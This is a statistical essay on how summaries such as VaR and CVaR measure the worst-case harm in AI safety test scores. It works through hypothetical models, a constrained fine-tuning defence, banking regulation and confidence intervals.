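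But GPT-5's worst score depends on a single run. A model that fails completely in 10% of runs has a 35% chance of having no complete failures in ten runs, and would then look as dependable as Claude Fable 5.

### From the worst response to a quantile

A quantile near the worst end of the ranking depends less on a single response than the maximum does. An earlier definition of unreliability used the 10th percentile of a model's score over many runs. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), which tests how well models diagnose the causes of faults, had only three runs per case, so it used the worst score instead. This was enough to distinguish two models. Luna solved 32% to 36% of cases in some runs but not in others, while the same was true of only 7% to 8% of cases for Sol.

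However, the worst of three is a milder standard than the 10th percentile. If scores vary continuously, an average of 1/(*k* + 1) of the distribution lies beyond the worst of *k* runs. That share is 25% for three runs, 10% for nine and 5% for 19. This also explains why the maximum drifts upward, since each additional response moves it further into the tail on average. With a quantile, the tester fixes the share in advance.

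For harm scores, let F(x) be the share of responses that score *x* or less. The quantile at tail level α is

VaR(α) = the smallest *x* for which F(x) ≥ α

With 1,000 responses ranked from least to most harmful, VaR at 0.95 is the 950th score. Model B has 980 responses that score 0, so its 950th score is 0. Model A has only 900, so its 950th score is 0.2. Model C has 920 responses at 0 and another 75 at 0.2, so its 950th score is also 0.2. Repeating this at other tail levels gives:

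| | VaR at 0.90 | VaR at 0.95 | VaR at 0.99 | VaR at 0.999 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

Model B looks safest at 0.95 and worst at 0.99. Its 20 complete failures make up 2% of its responses, so the 990th score is one of them but the 950th is not. Neither tail level is obviously the right one, so a developer who chose the level after seeing the scores could make model B come first or last.

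A quantile doesn't depend on how bad the scores beyond it are, so model C's VaR at 0.99 is 0.2, the same as model A's, despite model C's 5 complete failures. If model C had 10 complete failures and correspondingly fewer mild ones, its VaR would still be 0.2, but with 11 it would jump to 1.

This insensitivity is useful when the judge is unreliable. One false alarm raises model A's maximum to 1, but its VaR at 0.99 would rise to 1 only after 11 false alarms. A quantile also does not rise systematically with the number of prompts, as long as the mix of prompts stays the same. However, adding prompts that get harmless responses can still lower it. If the tester adds 9,000 requests that model B answers harmlessly, the 20 failures make up only 0.2% of responses, and VaR at 0.99 falls from 1 to 0.

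Quantiles are of little use when scores are pass–fail, as in most safety benchmarks. If a pass scores 0 and a failure scores 1, VaR at 0.95 is 1 when more than 5% of responses fail and 0 otherwise, which is less informative than the failure rate itself.

### When harms add up

Quantiles have a further weakness when harms accumulate. Suppose an AI system handles two independent requests for the same customer, and each has a 4% chance of causing a loss of 1. Either request alone causes no loss 96% of the time, so its VaR at 0.95 is 0. The total loss from both is distributed as follows:

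- no loss: 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16%
- a loss of 1: 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 7.68%
- a loss of 2: 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16%

A total of 0 now covers less than 95% of cases, so the VaR of the total is 1, even though each of the two requests has a VaR of 0. With 20 such requests, the VaR of the total is 2, although each request would still pass a check on its own. An organisation that approves each step of a long task because that step's VaR is 0 may therefore be accepting considerable risk on the whole task.

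In finance, a risk measure is subadditive if the risk of a total never exceeds the sum of the separate risks. CVaR always satisfies this rule, but quantiles can break it. High quantiles satisfy it for some losses, such as normally distributed ones, but harm scores that are mostly 0 with a few at 1 are far from normally distributed.

The problem arises when harms add up for the same person or organisation, not when a tester merges two lists of prompts and still scores each response separately. If 4% of responses on each list score 1 and the rest score 0, then 4% of responses on the merged list also score 1, and VaR at 0.95 remains 0. The quantile of a merged list always lies between the quantiles of its parts.

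### Quantiles as limits on the failure rate

A limit on a quantile is equivalent to a limit on a failure rate. VaR at 0.95 is at most 0.1 exactly when no more than 5% of the scores exceed 0.1. Engineers call this kind of requirement a chance constraint. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) adds one to fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular task. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data are harmless. Many existing defences limit the average damage to safety, which Entesari and Fazlyab argue is the wrong quantity to limit.

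The paper supports the argument with a short proof. Let μ be the limit on the mean, τ a threshold above μ that marks unacceptable damage, and ε a share of prompts. (This share is α in the paper, but it corresponds to 1 − α in the notation for quantiles.) If ε × τ is less than μ, the mean can stay within its limit while a share ε of the prompts exceeds the threshold. Suppose that share has a value slightly above τ and every other prompt has a value of 0. The mean is then slightly above ε × τ but still below μ. For example, with a limit of 0.02 on the mean, 5% of prompts can have a value of 0.4 (0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02). Model B reaches the same mean with 2% of prompts at 1.

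The condition that ε × τ is less than μ matters because, when no value is negative, the share of prompts above τ can never exceed μ/τ, a result known as Markov's inequality. A limit on the mean therefore limits how often large damage occurs, but only loosely. The objection is stronger if values can be negative, as they can in fine-tuning, where a model may become safer on some prompts. Improvements on easy prompts can then offset any number of serious regressions.

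For training, Entesari and Fazlyab define damage without a judge. They use 5,000 prompts with known safe responses and measure how much fine-tuning lowers the log-probability the model gives each response. They allow at most 5% of the examples to have a drop of more than 0.1, which is a fall of about 10% in the probability itself.

Ordinary training methods can't work with a count like this, because a small change to the model usually leaves the count unchanged and so doesn't show which direction would reduce it. Training therefore uses a ramp instead. Each example contributes 1 + 10 × (damage − 0.1), or 0 if that is negative, and the average contribution must not exceed 0.05. An example with damage above 0.1 contributes more than 1, so any model that meets the ramp condition also meets the original one.

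With these settings, however, the formula simplifies to 10 times the damage, or 0 for examples that improved, because 10 × 0.1 = 1. An average contribution of at most 0.05 therefore means an average damage of at most 0.005, with improvements counted as 0. So the training constraint is a limit on a mean, and it guarantees the 5% limit by Markov's inequality, because 0.005/0.1 = 0.05. It has the advantages of being stricter than a conventional average and not letting improvements cancel regressions, while still using a mean.

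The training method takes the ordinary fine-tuning step when that step satisfies the constraint, and otherwise changes the step as little as needed to satisfy it. This roughly doubles the time per step. The mathematical guarantee assumes exact measurements over all the safety examples, but in practice each step uses a batch of 10, and 5% of that is half an example.

### What the reported quantiles show

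In their main experiments, Entesari and Fazlyab gave three open-weight models additional safety training, then fine-tuned them on data in which half the examples were harmful requests with harmful answers. They then tested each model on 700 new harmful prompts. A classifier estimated the probability that each response was harmful in each of several categories, and the highest of these probabilities was the response's score. Responses that scored above 0.4 counted as failures.

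For Qwen-3.5-4B, fine-tuned to recognise the sentiment of film reviews, the results were:

| | Failure rate | Median | VaR at 0.90 | VaR at 0.99 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0% | 0.365 | 0.707 | 0.938 | 0.984 |
| After safety training | 35.0% | 0.296 | 0.738 | 0.961 | 1.000 |
| Then fine-tuned without a defence | 54.6% | 0.446 | 0.890 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Then fine-tuned with the constraint | 34.0% | 0.272 | 0.726 | 0.947 | 0.990 |

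With the constraint, the failure rate stayed at the level reached by safety training, while without a defence it rose by almost 20 percentage points. The constrained model failed on 31.1% of prompts when only 5% of the data was harmful, so ten times as much harmful data made little difference.

The first two rows are harder to interpret because safety training lowered the failure rate and the median but raised the upper quantiles and the maximum. Typical responses became safer, but the most suspicious ones became slightly more suspicious. Whether the model became safer depends on which column is used to judge it, although a rise of 0.03 in a quantile of 700 scores may be noise.

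The maximum score was practically useless for comparing defences. Across the experiment's nine fine-tuning methods, one of which had no defence, it ranged only from 0.990 to 1.000, while the failure rate ranged from 34.0% to 68.8%. Even VaR at 0.99 was at least 0.947 for all nine.

These quantiles also describe the classifier's confidence that responses are harmful, which may have little to do with how severe the harm is. A plainly worded insult could score 0.99, while subtle but dangerous instructions could score 0.5.

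The failure rate and the quantile diverged differently in the larger Qwen-3.5-9B. After fine-tuning on film reviews with the constraint, the failure rate was 53.9%, about the same as the 54.6% before fine-tuning, but VaR at 0.90 rose from 0.781 to 0.836. This can happen because limiting how many responses cross a threshold does not stop those already across it from getting worse. VaR also rose on the other two tasks, news classification and school mathematics, to 0.822 and 0.857. Some of these increases were only slightly larger than the variation between training runs, but VaR rose on all three tasks.

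Entesari and Fazlyab claim that their method "consistently wins across high-tail statistics", which is a little too strong even for the smaller model. On film reviews, a competing defence called SafeLoRA had a slightly lower VaR at 0.90 than their constrained model (0.721 against 0.726). The gap was wider on mathematics (0.720 against 0.780), but SafeLoRA solved only 13.5% of the problems, compared with 26.7% for the constrained model. Those figures fit Entesari and Fazlyab's explanation that SafeLoRA stays safe mainly by learning little.

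A bigger limitation is that the constraint measures damage relative to the model before fine-tuning. For two of the three models, the preceding safety training had raised the failure rate, from 43.4% to 54.6% for Qwen-3.5-9B and from 55.3% to 78.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. The constraint then preserved Llama's behaviour almost exactly, so the model still failed on 77.6% to 79.4% of the prompts after fine-tuning, depending on the task.

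## Conditional value-at-risk: the average of the worst share

Unlike VaR at 0.99, CVaR distinguishes model A from model C, because it averages all the scores in the tail. To calculate it at 0.95 from 1,000 responses, a tester ranks the responses by harm, takes the worst 50 and averages their scores:

- Model A: 50 × 0.2 = 10, and 10 / 50 = 0.2
- Model B: 20 × 1 + 30 × 0 = 20, and 20 / 50 = 0.4
- Model C: 5 × 1 + 45 × 0.2 = 14, and 14 / 50 = 0.28

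The same calculation at other tail levels gives:

| | CVaR at 0 | CVaR at 0.90 | CVaR at 0.95 | CVaR at 0.99 | CVaR at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Model B | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Model C | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.6 | 1 |

At a tail level of 0, the tail contains every response, so CVaR is the mean. At 0.999, it contains only one response in 1,000, so CVaR is the maximum. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) proved in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that CVaR never falls or jumps as the tail level rises. Model B's quantile jumps from 0 to 1 just above 0.98, but its CVaR rises gradually, from 0.4 at 0.95 to 0.8 at 0.975 and 1 at 0.98. At every tail level, Model B's CVaR is at least as high as that of the other two models.

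The tail level can still affect a ranking. If model A had 300 mild failures instead of 100, its CVaR would be higher than model B's at tail levels below 0.90 and lower at levels above 0.90.

A judge's mistake affects CVaR less than it affects the maximum. One false alarm raises model A's maximum from 0.2 to 1, but raises its CVaR only to 0.216 at the 0.95 level and 0.28 at the 0.99 level.

### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

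Ranking is enough when the scores are already in a table. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, had a harder problem. They wanted to find the investment portfolio with the lowest CVaR, and any change to a portfolio can change which losses are in the tail. Their solution was a formula that doesn't require anyone to identify the tail first:

CVaR(α) = the minimum over t of { t + E[max(X − t, 0)] / (1 − α) }

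X is the harm score of a randomly chosen response, and E means the average over all responses. The number t is a trial threshold. The expression max(X − t, 0) is the amount by which a score exceeds the threshold, or 0 if it doesn't. Dividing the average excess by 1 − α spreads it over the tail alone instead of over all the responses. For model C at 0.95, four trial thresholds give:

| Threshold t | Average excess over t | t + average excess / 0.05 |
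|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.34 |
| 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.55 |

The minimum is 0.28, at a threshold t of 0.2, which is also model C's VaR. Raising t by 0.01 adds 0.01 to the first term and lowers the second by 0.01 times the share of scores above t, divided by 0.05. The total therefore falls while more than 5% of the scores are above t and rises once fewer than 5% are. The turning point is the quantile that defines VaR, so a single minimisation gives both VaR and CVaR.

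Rockafellar and Uryasev could therefore vary the portfolio and the threshold together. With a finite list of scenarios, the task becomes a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly.

Because CVaR is the minimum over all thresholds, every other threshold gives a value at least as high, and CVaR itself is never below VaR. So if the formula gives 0.1 or less at even one threshold when α = 0.95, at most 5% of the scores exceed 0.1. Entesari and Fazlyab's training constraint is the special case t = 0, which requires the average damage divided by 0.05 to be at most 0.1. Training that also adjusted t could meet the same 5% limit while restricting the model less.

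### Tied scores

Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed that the probability distribution has no jumps, which rules out ties, and left other cases to a later paper. Without ties, CVaR equals the average of all scores at or above the quantile, E[X given X ≥ VaR]. Many descriptions of CVaR give this simpler formula as the definition, but it fails badly on harm scores. At 0.95, the three models come out as follows:

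| | VaR | Responses at or above VaR | Their average score | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Model B | 0 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Model C | 0.2 | 80 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Model B's quantile is 0, and every response scores at least 0, so the simple formula averages all 1,000 responses and returns the mean. Model B then looks ten times safer than model A, even though its worst 50 responses are on average twice as harmful. Averaging only the scores strictly above the quantile doesn't fix this, because the result is 1 for models B and C and undefined for model A, which has no scores above 0.2.

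Acerbi and Tasche's definition counts only as many of the tied responses as it takes to fill the tail. In the notation for harm scores, with *v* for VaR, it is

CVaR(α) = { E[X, counting only scores above *v*] + *v* × (1 − α − share of scores above *v*) } / (1 − α)

For model C, the five scores of 1 make up 0.5% of the responses and contribute 0.005 to the first term. Scores of 0.2 fill the remaining 4.5% of the tail and contribute 0.2 × 0.045 = 0.009. The total is 0.014, and dividing by 0.05 gives 0.28. A talk abstract titled *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes the same correction as a weighted average of VaR and the mean of the scores above it, which for model C is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28.

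A tester who ranks the responses and averages the worst 50 gets the correct CVaR even if some scores tie. When the tail isn't a whole number of responses, the last one gets a fractional weight. For the 901 prompts in SHARP, the worst 5% is 45.05 responses, so the 46th gets a weight of 0.05. Acerbi and Tasche also proved that this average converges to the true CVaR as the sample grows, even when the sample quantile keeps switching between two values. VaR at 0.98 would switch between 0 and 1 from sample to sample if a model's true failure probability were exactly 2%.

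Ties are normal in safety tests. A judge like the one Angell and colleagues use has only five possible scores, so at least 200 of any 1,000 responses must share a score. The same problem arises in finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev's later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extends the theory to distributions with ties because models based on finite samples are so common.

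### Pass–fail scores

With pass–fail scores, every response is tied with many others. Suppose a share *p* of responses fail and score 1, and the rest score 0. If *p* is smaller than the tail, the tail contains all the failures and some harmless responses. If *p* is larger, the tail contains nothing but failures. Therefore

CVaR(α) = min(1, *p* / (1 − α))

For pass–fail benchmarks, CVaR adds nothing to the failure rate and may lose information. At the 0.95 level, it is 20 times the failure rate until that rate reaches 5%, and 1 from then on. Below 5%, it ranks models exactly as the failure rate does. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview responded harmfully to about 0.8% and 2.2% of requests, so their CVaRs would be about 0.16 and 0.44. Above 5%, CVaR cannot rank models. In the MLCommons jailbreak test, the violation rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, but CVaR would have been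 1 both times.

Graded scores solve this problem only if enough responses score above 0. When fewer than 5% do, the worst 5% contains all the harm, and CVaR at 0.95 is 20 times the mean. A tester who wants CVaR to add to what the mean shows about a well-defended model has to choose a tail smaller than the share of responses that score above 0.

CVaR can also be computed from each prompt's failure probability instead of a graded score. With one pass–fail response per prompt, the model that always fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts and the one that fails 2% of the time on every prompt both have a CVaR of about 0.4 at the 0.95 level. With failure probabilities as scores, CVaR stays at 0.4 for the first model and drops to 0.02 for the second, because no prompt is worse than any other. However, if those probabilities were estimated from only 10 responses per prompt, the second model's CVaR would be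 about 0.13, because the worst 5% would consist of prompts that happened to produce at least one failure.

### A worse mix of prompts

CVaR is also the highest mean harm a tester could get by reweighting the prompts within a limit. In an ordinary mean over 1,000 prompts, each prompt has a weight of 0.001. Suppose each weight may fall as low as 0 or rise to at most 1/(1 − α) times its original value, and the weights must still add up to 1. At α = 0.95, the limit is 20 times the original weight, or 0.02. The mean is highest when the worst 50 prompts each have a weight of 0.02 and the others have 0, and that mean is CVaR. Acerbi and Tasche prove a closely related result, that CVaR is the worst average over any group that makes up at least the tail share, as long as the distribution allows a group of exactly that size.

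Besides describing severe harm, CVaR can bound the mean harm in real use when a developer doesn't know how the test prompts differ from real requests. If no prompt is more than 20 times as common in real use as in the test, the mean harm in real use is at most CVaR at 0.95. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of prompts on eleven hazards, and nine in ten real requests concern one of those hazards, spread evenly over its prompts. Each of these prompts would then be 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 times as common in real use as in the test, well within the limit of 20.

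The guarantee is often too cautious to be useful. For the eleven hazards in the MLCommons test, CVaR at 0.95 gives an upper limit of 1, which no score between 0 and 1 can exceed anyway. The calculation with nine in ten requests about sexual content gave 18.4%. CVaR is higher because it allows for a shift toward the worst prompts within each hazard as well as toward the worst hazard.

Against a determined attacker, however, the limit may not be cautious enough. Someone who finds one of model B's 20 weak prompts can send it every time, which raises its weight by a factor of 1,000 and the mean harm to 1. Reweighting also can't account for prompts that the test left out.

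Adding harmless prompts dilutes CVaR just as it dilutes the mean. If a tester adds 9,000 prompts that model B answers harmlessly, the worst 5% grows from 50 responses to 500. Their total harm is still 20, so CVaR at 0.95 falls from 0.4 to 20 / 500 = 0.04. Models A and C also fall to 0.04 in the same test because all their harmful responses now fit into the tail, so the three models are tied again. Raising the tail level to 0.995 restores the original values, since the tail is again the worst 50 responses. A published CVaR should therefore be accompanied by both the tail level and a description of the prompts.

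### Adding up harms

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk should have, and called measures with all four "coherent". For harm scores, the properties are:

- Monotonicity: if one model's response is at least as harmful as another's in every case, its risk is at least as high.
- Subadditivity: the risk of a total is never more than the sum of the separate risks.
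- Positive homogeneity: doubling every score doubles the risk, and likewise for any other positive factor.
- Translation invariance: adding a fixed amount to every score adds the same amount to the risk.

VaR has every property except subadditivity. The example of two independent requests, each with a 4% chance of a loss of 1, shows how CVaR passes where VaR fails. The worst 5% of cases for one request consists of the 4% with a loss and another 1% without, so its CVaR at 0.95 is 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8. For both requests together, the worst 5% consists of the 0.16% of cases with a loss of 2 and another 4.84% with a loss of 1:

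(0.0016 × 2 + 0.0484 × 1) / 0.05 = 1.03

| | One request | Sum of the two separate risks | Risk of the total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR at 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of losses at or above VaR | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1.02 |
| CVaR at 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.03 |

Only CVaR passes the test. The simple formula that ignores ties fails almost as badly as VaR, so the correction for ties matters here too. Acerbi and Tasche make the same point with two bonds that never default together.

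Because CVaR is subadditive, an organisation that approves the steps of a long task one at a time can add up their CVaRs to get a safe upper limit on the CVaR of the total harm, even if the steps tend to fail together. If both requests above always failed at the same time, the CVaR of the total would equal that sum, 1.6. The limit can be far too high when the steps are independent. With 20 such requests, the sum is 16, but the CVaR of the total is about 3.

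Coherence is not a reason to prefer CVaR to every other summary, since the mean and the maximum are coherent as well.

### Spectral and entropic measures

CVaR gives every response in the tail the same weight and ignores the rest, which is a rather abrupt distinction between the 50th-worst response and the 51st. Other measures change the weights gradually. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Risk Control*, a method for choosing the standing instructions given to a chatbot, write a whole family of measures as

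risk = ∫ ψ(β) × Q(β) dβ, for β from 0 to 1

Q(β) is the quantile at level β, and ψ(β) is the weight on that quantile. The weights can't be negative and must integrate to 1. A constant weight of 1 gives the mean. A weight of 0 below α and 1/(1 − α) above it gives CVaR, and putting all the weight on a single quantile gives VaR.

A measure is coherent if its weight never decreases as the scores get worse. Acerbi called such measures spectral. CVaR is spectral, and so is an average of the mean and CVaR. VaR isn't, because its weight drops back to 0 beyond the quantile. The average maximum of *k* randomly drawn responses is also spectral, with the weight *k*β^(*k*−1). Gehman and colleagues calculated this average for passages written without a prompt.

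Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, describe the large theory that grew out of the work of Artzner and colleagues, with links to the study of preferences under uncertainty. One well-known measure in that theory, the entropic risk measure, has no tail at all. It converts each score to an exponential, takes the average and converts the result back:

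entropic risk = (1/θ) × ln E[exp(θX)]

The positive number θ sets how much extra weight severe harm gets. Close to 0, the result is nearly the mean, and as θ grows it approaches the maximum. For the three models, these measures give:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the mean plus half of CVaR at 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Average maximum of 50 random responses | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
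| Entropic risk, θ = 1 | 0.022 | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 10 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

All of them rank the models in the same order as CVaR at 0.95, but the gaps differ greatly. Entropic risk isn't coherent, because doubling every score more than doubles it. At θ = 10, doubling the scores would raise model B's value from 0.61 to 1.61. Entropic risk also depends on θ, which is harder to explain to a non-specialist than "the worst 5%".

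### Why bank regulators switched

Banks must hold capital against possible trading losses, and for years the required amount depended on VaR at 99%. In 2012 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, proposed replacing VaR with CVaR, under the name expected shortfall. Its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) says the main reason is that VaR doesn't capture tail risk, and notes that the old rules gave banks an incentive to take on more of that risk. A trade with a 0.5% chance of ruin may leave VaR at 99% unchanged, however large the loss would be. A developer whose target was VaR at 0.99 would have a similar incentive, since fixing model C's 5 complete failures wouldn't improve the result.

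The Committee also lowered the confidence level from 99% to 97.5%. It said that expected shortfall at 97.5% would capture a broadly similar amount of risk to VaR at 99%, while generally giving more stable results and often reacting less to extreme outliers. The similarity follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formulas for normally distributed losses, which put VaR at 99% at 2.33 standard deviations above the mean loss and CVaR at 97.5% at 2.34. The Basel Committee (2016) adopted the change in its revised rules.

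Harm scores are not normally distributed, so the two levels are not interchangeable in a safety test. Model A scores 0.2 on both measures. Model C's score rises from 0.2 to 0.36 because the new measure counts its complete failures, while model B's falls from 1 to 0.8. The argument for averaging the tail also applies to safety tests, but it doesn't justify using the 97.5% level there.

### Can anyone check a forecast of CVaR?

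The main technical objection to the switch is about comparing forecasts. A bank forecasts its risk each day and later sees the loss, and regulators want to know whose forecasts are better. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) explains the usual approach, which is to penalize each forecast based on the actual outcome and compare the average penalties. This works only if the summary being forecast is "elicitable", meaning that some penalty rule has its lowest expected value at the true answer. The mean is elicitable, with squared error as the penalty, and so are quantiles.

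CVaR is not elicitable. *What is the best risk measure in practice* (2013) recounts the proof by the statistician Tilmann Gneiting, who showed that if two distributions have the same value of an elicitable summary, every mixture of them must have that value too. CVaR fails this condition. Model A's 1,000 prompts have a CVaR of 0.2 at 0.95. A second list of 1,000 prompts, on which a model fails completely 10 times and is otherwise harmless, also has a CVaR of 10 / 50 = 0.2. In the merged list, the worst 100 responses are the 10 complete failures and 90 of Model A's responses with a harm score of 0.2, so CVaR is (10 + 18) / 100 = 0.28.

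Suppose some penalty rule worked for CVaR. A forecast of 0.2 would then have the lowest average penalty on each list. The average penalty on the merged list is halfway between the averages on the two lists, so 0.2 would have the lowest average penalty there too. But the merged list's CVaR is 0.28, so no such rule can exist.

Fissler and Ziegel replied in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015) that VaR and CVaR are elicitable as a pair, under mild conditions. A forecaster states both numbers, and a single penalty judges them together. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula helps explain why this is possible, because VaR is the threshold at which its minimum occurs and CVaR is the minimum itself. For a forecast of *v* for VaR and *e* for CVaR, and an actual score of *x*, one penalty that works when *e* is positive is

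ln(*e*) + { *v* + max(*x* − *v*, 0) / (1 − α) } / *e*

For any fixed *v*, the average penalty is lowest when *e* equals the average of the expression in braces. The expression's average is lowest when *v* is VaR, and it then equals CVaR. For model C at 0.95, the penalty averages −0.27 for the correct forecast (*v* = 0.2, *e* = 0.28) and −0.22 for a forecast of *v* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.4.

Risk.net's *In-depth introduction* reports that regulators planned to keep checking banks' models against VaR even after moving the capital rules to expected shortfall. Another option is to forecast the quantile first and then treat the average beyond it as an ordinary mean. Some other measures are both coherent and elicitable. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) discusses one based on expectiles, which are averages that weight errors in one direction more heavily than in the other.

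The objection matters much less for a safety tester than for a bank, because calculating CVaR from scores that a judge has already assigned involves no forecast. The objection would matter if developers predicted the tail of harm in deployment and an auditor wanted to compare their predictions with what happened. The auditor should then ask for both VaR and CVaR.

### Training on the worst responses

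Developers can also train a model to improve its CVaR directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a model to raise the average reward a scoring model gives its responses. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, instead gradually restrict training to the responses with the lowest rewards. They start with the whole batch so that the model also learns from good responses. In the settings they compared, the final share was the worst 20% to 40%, a much larger tail than the 5% or 1% typical of risk measurement.

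The team tested this on two early language models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. One task was to complete a film review in a positive tone, whatever the tone of its opening. For the most negative openings, GPT-2's average sentiment score was −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after the risk-averse version, where higher is more positive. The results varied a lot between the three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51. The risk-averse model's advantage was smaller but clearer on openings from RealToxicityPrompts, where it scored 2.83 against 2.56 (higher is less toxic), with standard deviations below 0.1. The risk-averse model was slightly worse at predicting ordinary review text.

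These scores are averages over the most difficult prompts, so they don't measure CVaR over the most harmful responses. A model could improve its average score on these prompts and still occasionally produce a response as toxic as before.

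## How much each summary varies on a finite test set

Model B's CVaR of 0.40 and model C's of 0.28 both come from a single test of 1,000 prompts. Another 1,000 prompts of the same kind would have produced somewhat different figures. When a summary depends on 5 or 20 severe failures, a few more or fewer can change the comparison.

### Intervals for a failure rate

If each response is an independent draw from the population of prompts that the tester cares about, the number of complete failures follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a biased coin. The standard Clopper–Pearson interval collects all the failure rates that fit the observed count. For model B, the lower limit is the rate at which 20 or more failures would occur in only 2.5% of tests, and the upper limit is the rate at which 20 or fewer would. That gives about 1.2% to 3.1%. Model C's five complete failures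 give 0.16% to 1.16%. (If only these particular 1,000 prompts matter, the intervals are too wide, because they allow for a different choice of prompts.)

The two intervals are close but do not overlap, and a direct comparison also separates the models. If their true rates were equal, their 25 complete failures would split at least as unevenly as 20 to 5 only about 1 time in 250. Models A and C are harder to tell apart. Model C had all five of their complete failures, but if their true rates were equal, one of them would have all five 1 time in 16.

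A rough margin of error for a count of *k* rare failures is 2√*k*, so model B has 20 ± 9 complete failures and model C has 5 ± 4.5. Precision therefore depends on the number of failures found, and only indirectly on the number of prompts. A tester needs nearly 400 failures to estimate a failure rate to within a tenth of its value, which would take about 77,000 prompts at model C's rate.

### Standard errors for the mean and CVaR

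The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √*n*, and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side. Model C's scores have a variance of 0.0076, so the standard error is √(0.0076 / 1,000) = 0.0028 and the mean is 0.02 ± 0.005.

For CVaR, the calculation starts from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, with the sample VaR as the threshold. A proof in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) replaces the sample VaR with the true one and treats the difference as a remainder, which shrinks as the test grows. Once VaR is a fixed number, only the excesses over it vary from test to test. Their sum has *n* independent terms, so

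variance of CVaR ≈ Var[max(X − VaR, 0)] / (n(1 − α)²)

At the 0.95 level, model C's VaR is 0.2. The excess is 0.8 for 0.5% of responses and 0 for the others, so its variance is 0.8² × 0.005 × 0.995 = 0.0032. Dividing by 1,000 × 0.05² = 2.5 gives 0.0013. The standard error is the square root, 0.036, and the margin is 0.07. The same steps give the following 95% intervals:

| | Mean harm | CVaR at 0.95 | CVaR at 0.99 |
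|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.020 ± 0.004 | 0.20 ± 0 | 0.20 ± 0 |
| Model B | 0.020 ± 0.009 | 0.40 ± 0.17 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Model C | 0.020 ± 0.005 | 0.28 ± 0.07 | 0.60 ± 0.35 |

The difference of 0.12 between models B and C in CVaR at 0.95 is within its margin of error, which is 0.19 if the errors in the two estimates are independent. Because the models answered the same prompts, these errors may partly cancel, but the margin would still be 0.15 even if all of model C's complete failures came on prompts that model B also failed. With independent errors and the same proportions of failures, the test would need about 2,400 prompts for the difference to exceed its margin.

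The number of complete failures separates models B and C, but CVaR doesn't. Model C's tail contains 45 mild failures, while 30 of the 50 responses in model B's tail are harmless. The mild failures bring model C's CVaR closer to model B's but don't reduce the noise in model B's.

The zeros in the table come from tails in which every response has the same score. A zero is reasonable for model B at 0.99. The model's failure rate is above 1% even at the lower end of its interval, so complete failures fill the worst 1%. Model A's zeros are misleading because they depend on the assumption that the model never fails completely, which 1,000 prompts can't establish.

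The normal approximation behind the "±" is also rough with only five events. Model C's CVaR is 0.2 + 0.8 × (rate of complete failure) / (1 − α), as long as that rate is at most 1 − α. Putting the Clopper–Pearson limits for the rate into this formula gives a better interval. At the 0.99 level, the interval is 0.33 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.95 from the normal approximation. At the 0.95 level, it is 0.23 to 0.39, compared with 0.21 to 0.35.

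### The mean can be just as unstable

Relative to its size, the mean is no more stable than CVaR for models B and C, although people sometimes prefer it because it uses all the data and so ought to vary less. Model C's mean has a relative margin of 27%, and its CVaR at 0.95 has a relative margin of 25%. The mean also depends on rare events, since the five complete failures contribute a quarter of the mean and 63% of the variance. For model B, both relative margins are 43%, because its CVaR is 20 times its mean. With a severity weight of 100 for complete failures, model C's mean would be 0.515 ± 0.44.

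CVaR is less stable at a higher tail level. Between 0.95 and 0.99, model C's margin grows fivefold, from 0.07 to 0.35, because the formula divides the same excesses by a tail one-fifth the size. The proportional margin rises from 25% to 58%. A tester may therefore need several times as many prompts to estimate CVaR as precisely at 0.99 as at 0.95.

### Quantiles and the maximum

The usual formula for a quantile's standard error divides by the density of scores near the quantile. Harm scores that take only a few values have no density, and their quantiles either stay the same from one test set to the next or jump to another value. If model B's true failure rate is exactly 2%, about 56% of tests would have 20 or fewer failures and a VaR of 0 at the 0.98 level, and the other 44% would have a VaR of 1. At the 0.95 level, almost every test would have a VaR of 0, and at the 0.99 level, about 99%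 of tests would have a VaR of 1.

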